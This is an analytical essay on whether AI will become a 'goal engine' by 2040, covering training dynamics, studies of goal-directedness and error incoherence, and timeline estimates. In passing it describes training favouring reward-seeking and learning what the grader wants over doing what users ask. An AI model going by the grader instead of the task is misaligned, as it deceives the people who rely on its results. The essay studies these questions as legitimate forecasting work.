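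A computer engineer who had worked on AI chips argued that the comparison might fail because AI is much less reliable than processors. Processors spread because their components are cheap and hardly ever break, so a microwave oven can run needless computations and still work. Even so, engineers don't fully trust a processor where a failure could hurt someone. The designer of one water heater added a fuse that melts if the chip leaves the heating element on. Shapira replied that special circuits use the same electronics and are no safer, and that general AI should likewise be at least as reliable as narrow AI. He is right about chips, but his claim about AI has to be tested, and the results so far are mixed. General models write most of the code at leading companies, but they lost money in all 15 of Andon Labs' businesses.

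A deeper weakness of the comparison is that the ability to run any program is easy to achieve. Even CSS, the language that sets the fonts and colours of web pages, turned out to have it. People do the hard work of writing the program, whereas a goal engine receives only the goal and has to do the equivalent work itself. The history of chips is therefore good evidence that buyers like general machines, but not that a machine able to accept any goal will be good at achieving it.

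Training offers a better argument for generality. The post *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to compare reasoning about how to earn rewards with behaviour that happens to earn them in one setting. In this model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

For example, suppose a company has the budget for 100,000 training attempts. If it spreads them evenly over 10 tasks, the model has 10,000 chances to learn a trick that works on only one task. If it spreads them over 10,000 tasks, the model has only 10 chances to learn that trick. In both cases, it has all 100,000 chances to learn a strategy that works on every task.

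AI companies want their models to do every kind of office work, so they have good reason to make training more varied. That should favour general strategies, but not necessarily the pursuit of long-term goals, since finding out what the grader wants and doing what the user asked are also general strategies. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one training run rather than more and less varied training, so their results fit the post's prediction only loosely.

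### Whether companies would rather sell tools

The engineer also expected companies to prefer bounded tools. A company could shrink a general model to fit one job, freeze its weights, restrict its inputs and keep it away from anything it could damage. Drexler's world of separate AI services depends on the same preference.

In the interview with Shapira, Byrnes listed "we'll just use AI as a tool, not an agent" among the predictions that language models have made obsolete. Companies now sell agents that browse the internet and change files on their own. But Shapira said these agents had surprised him too. He had expected a capable AI to pursue even a task as simple as fetching a cup of coffee without limit. Instead, coding agents do the job, stop and wait for the next instruction.

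So companies have given up one kind of limit and kept another. This matters less for a goal engine than it seems to, because the definition doesn't require a system to pursue goals indefinitely. A system that built a profitable company and then stopped would qualify, but a set of tools that each handled one step while a person decided what came next would not.

### How fully models use their abilities

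The experiments so far measure pieces of goal pursuit. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models use the abilities they have when someone gives them a goal. Their score compares a model's actual performance with random choice and with the performance its abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (full use of abilities − random)

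In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. If the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres tall, the best tower is 18 centimetres and a random one averages 16. A model scores 0.5 if it can measure well enough to find the best pair every time but its towers average 17 centimetres. To find out what each model could do, the researchers separately tested skills such as measuring, then simulated a model that used them fully.

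They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of a full score. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't bring it to a full score.

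The more skilled models were also not always more goal-directed. Two GPT-4 models carried out building instructions almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and the models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on every task. That suggests goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait that developers could measure and train.

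The study is weak evidence of how goal-directed AI is in late 2026, because it used models from early 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's responses. A model that took too few measurements may also have been pursuing another aim from its training, such as finishing quickly. Even so, the study shows that a test of ability can't replace a test of goal pursuit.

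*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives mixed evidence on how steadily an AI agent pursues goals. The agent it tested coped well with intermediate goals and with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. An agent that changed course at every such cue would struggle to build a company.

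### Errors that don't serve any goal

If AI were turning into a consistent optimiser, its remaining failures might be expected to look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that recurs on every attempt, as with a clock that always runs ten minutes fast, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers measured incoherence as variance's share of the total error.

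Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this comparison, which groups questions by reasoning length, doesn't establish the paper's conclusion. Models do reason longer about harder questions. But Hägele's team also compared long and short attempts at the same question, and the long ones were more incoherent though about as accurate.

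The effect of size was less clear. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

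The LessWrong user RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that a share of error reveals little about how well a system pursues goals. Two hypothetical models show the problem:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% |

The stronger model makes a tenth of the error and is much better at reaching its goal, but it counts as three times as incoherent. The paper's side agreed in a reply that the word was confusing and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The paper now calls its measure "error-incoherence".

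RobertM's objection greatly weakens the paper as evidence against a goal engine, but the paper still identifies a practical problem for long jobs. Averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to their number, so ten attempts would cut the stronger model's error from 0.04 to 0.013. An AI founder could draft ten business plans and combine them, but it would get only one attempt at signing a lease or talking to a customer. It would need to catch its mistakes before acting, or choose actions it could reverse.

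A commenter on RobertM's post added that Google is far more capable but less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees. Its parts duplicate work and work toward different goals. AI could grow powerful in the same way, as a collection of skills and agents that only partly serve one purpose. By Shapira's definition, such a collection would still be a goal engine if, as a whole, it reliably turned a given goal into results.

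### How long expert AI could come before a goal engine

The time between expert AI and a goal engine depends on which experts the AI has matched. An Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher could come years before a goal engine, because each works in a single field where results often come back within days. With Top-Expert-Dominating AI the gap would be short, because the cognitive tasks it mastered would include managing a company. People can describe that task only by its results, so AI that did it better than the best managers would already be choosing its actions by their consequences over months or years.

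A gap between expert AI and a goal engine matters for Shapira's date only if expert AI comes late. Developers could take ten years to turn expert AI into a goal engine and still finish before 2040 if it arrived in 2029, but even four years would be too long if it arrived in 2037. Someone might give expert AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and think that, if it does, there is a 20% chance it will come too late to become a goal engine in time or will never become one. That person should give the goal engine a 64% chance by 2040.

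A goal engine might never be built, but everyone able to build one would have to hold back. If ten companies could build one, and each independently had an 80% chance of sticking to bounded tools until 2040, the chance that all ten would do so is about 11%. A law that bound them all, or a flaw that made every long-running agent unreliable, would make it much more likely that none of them built one.
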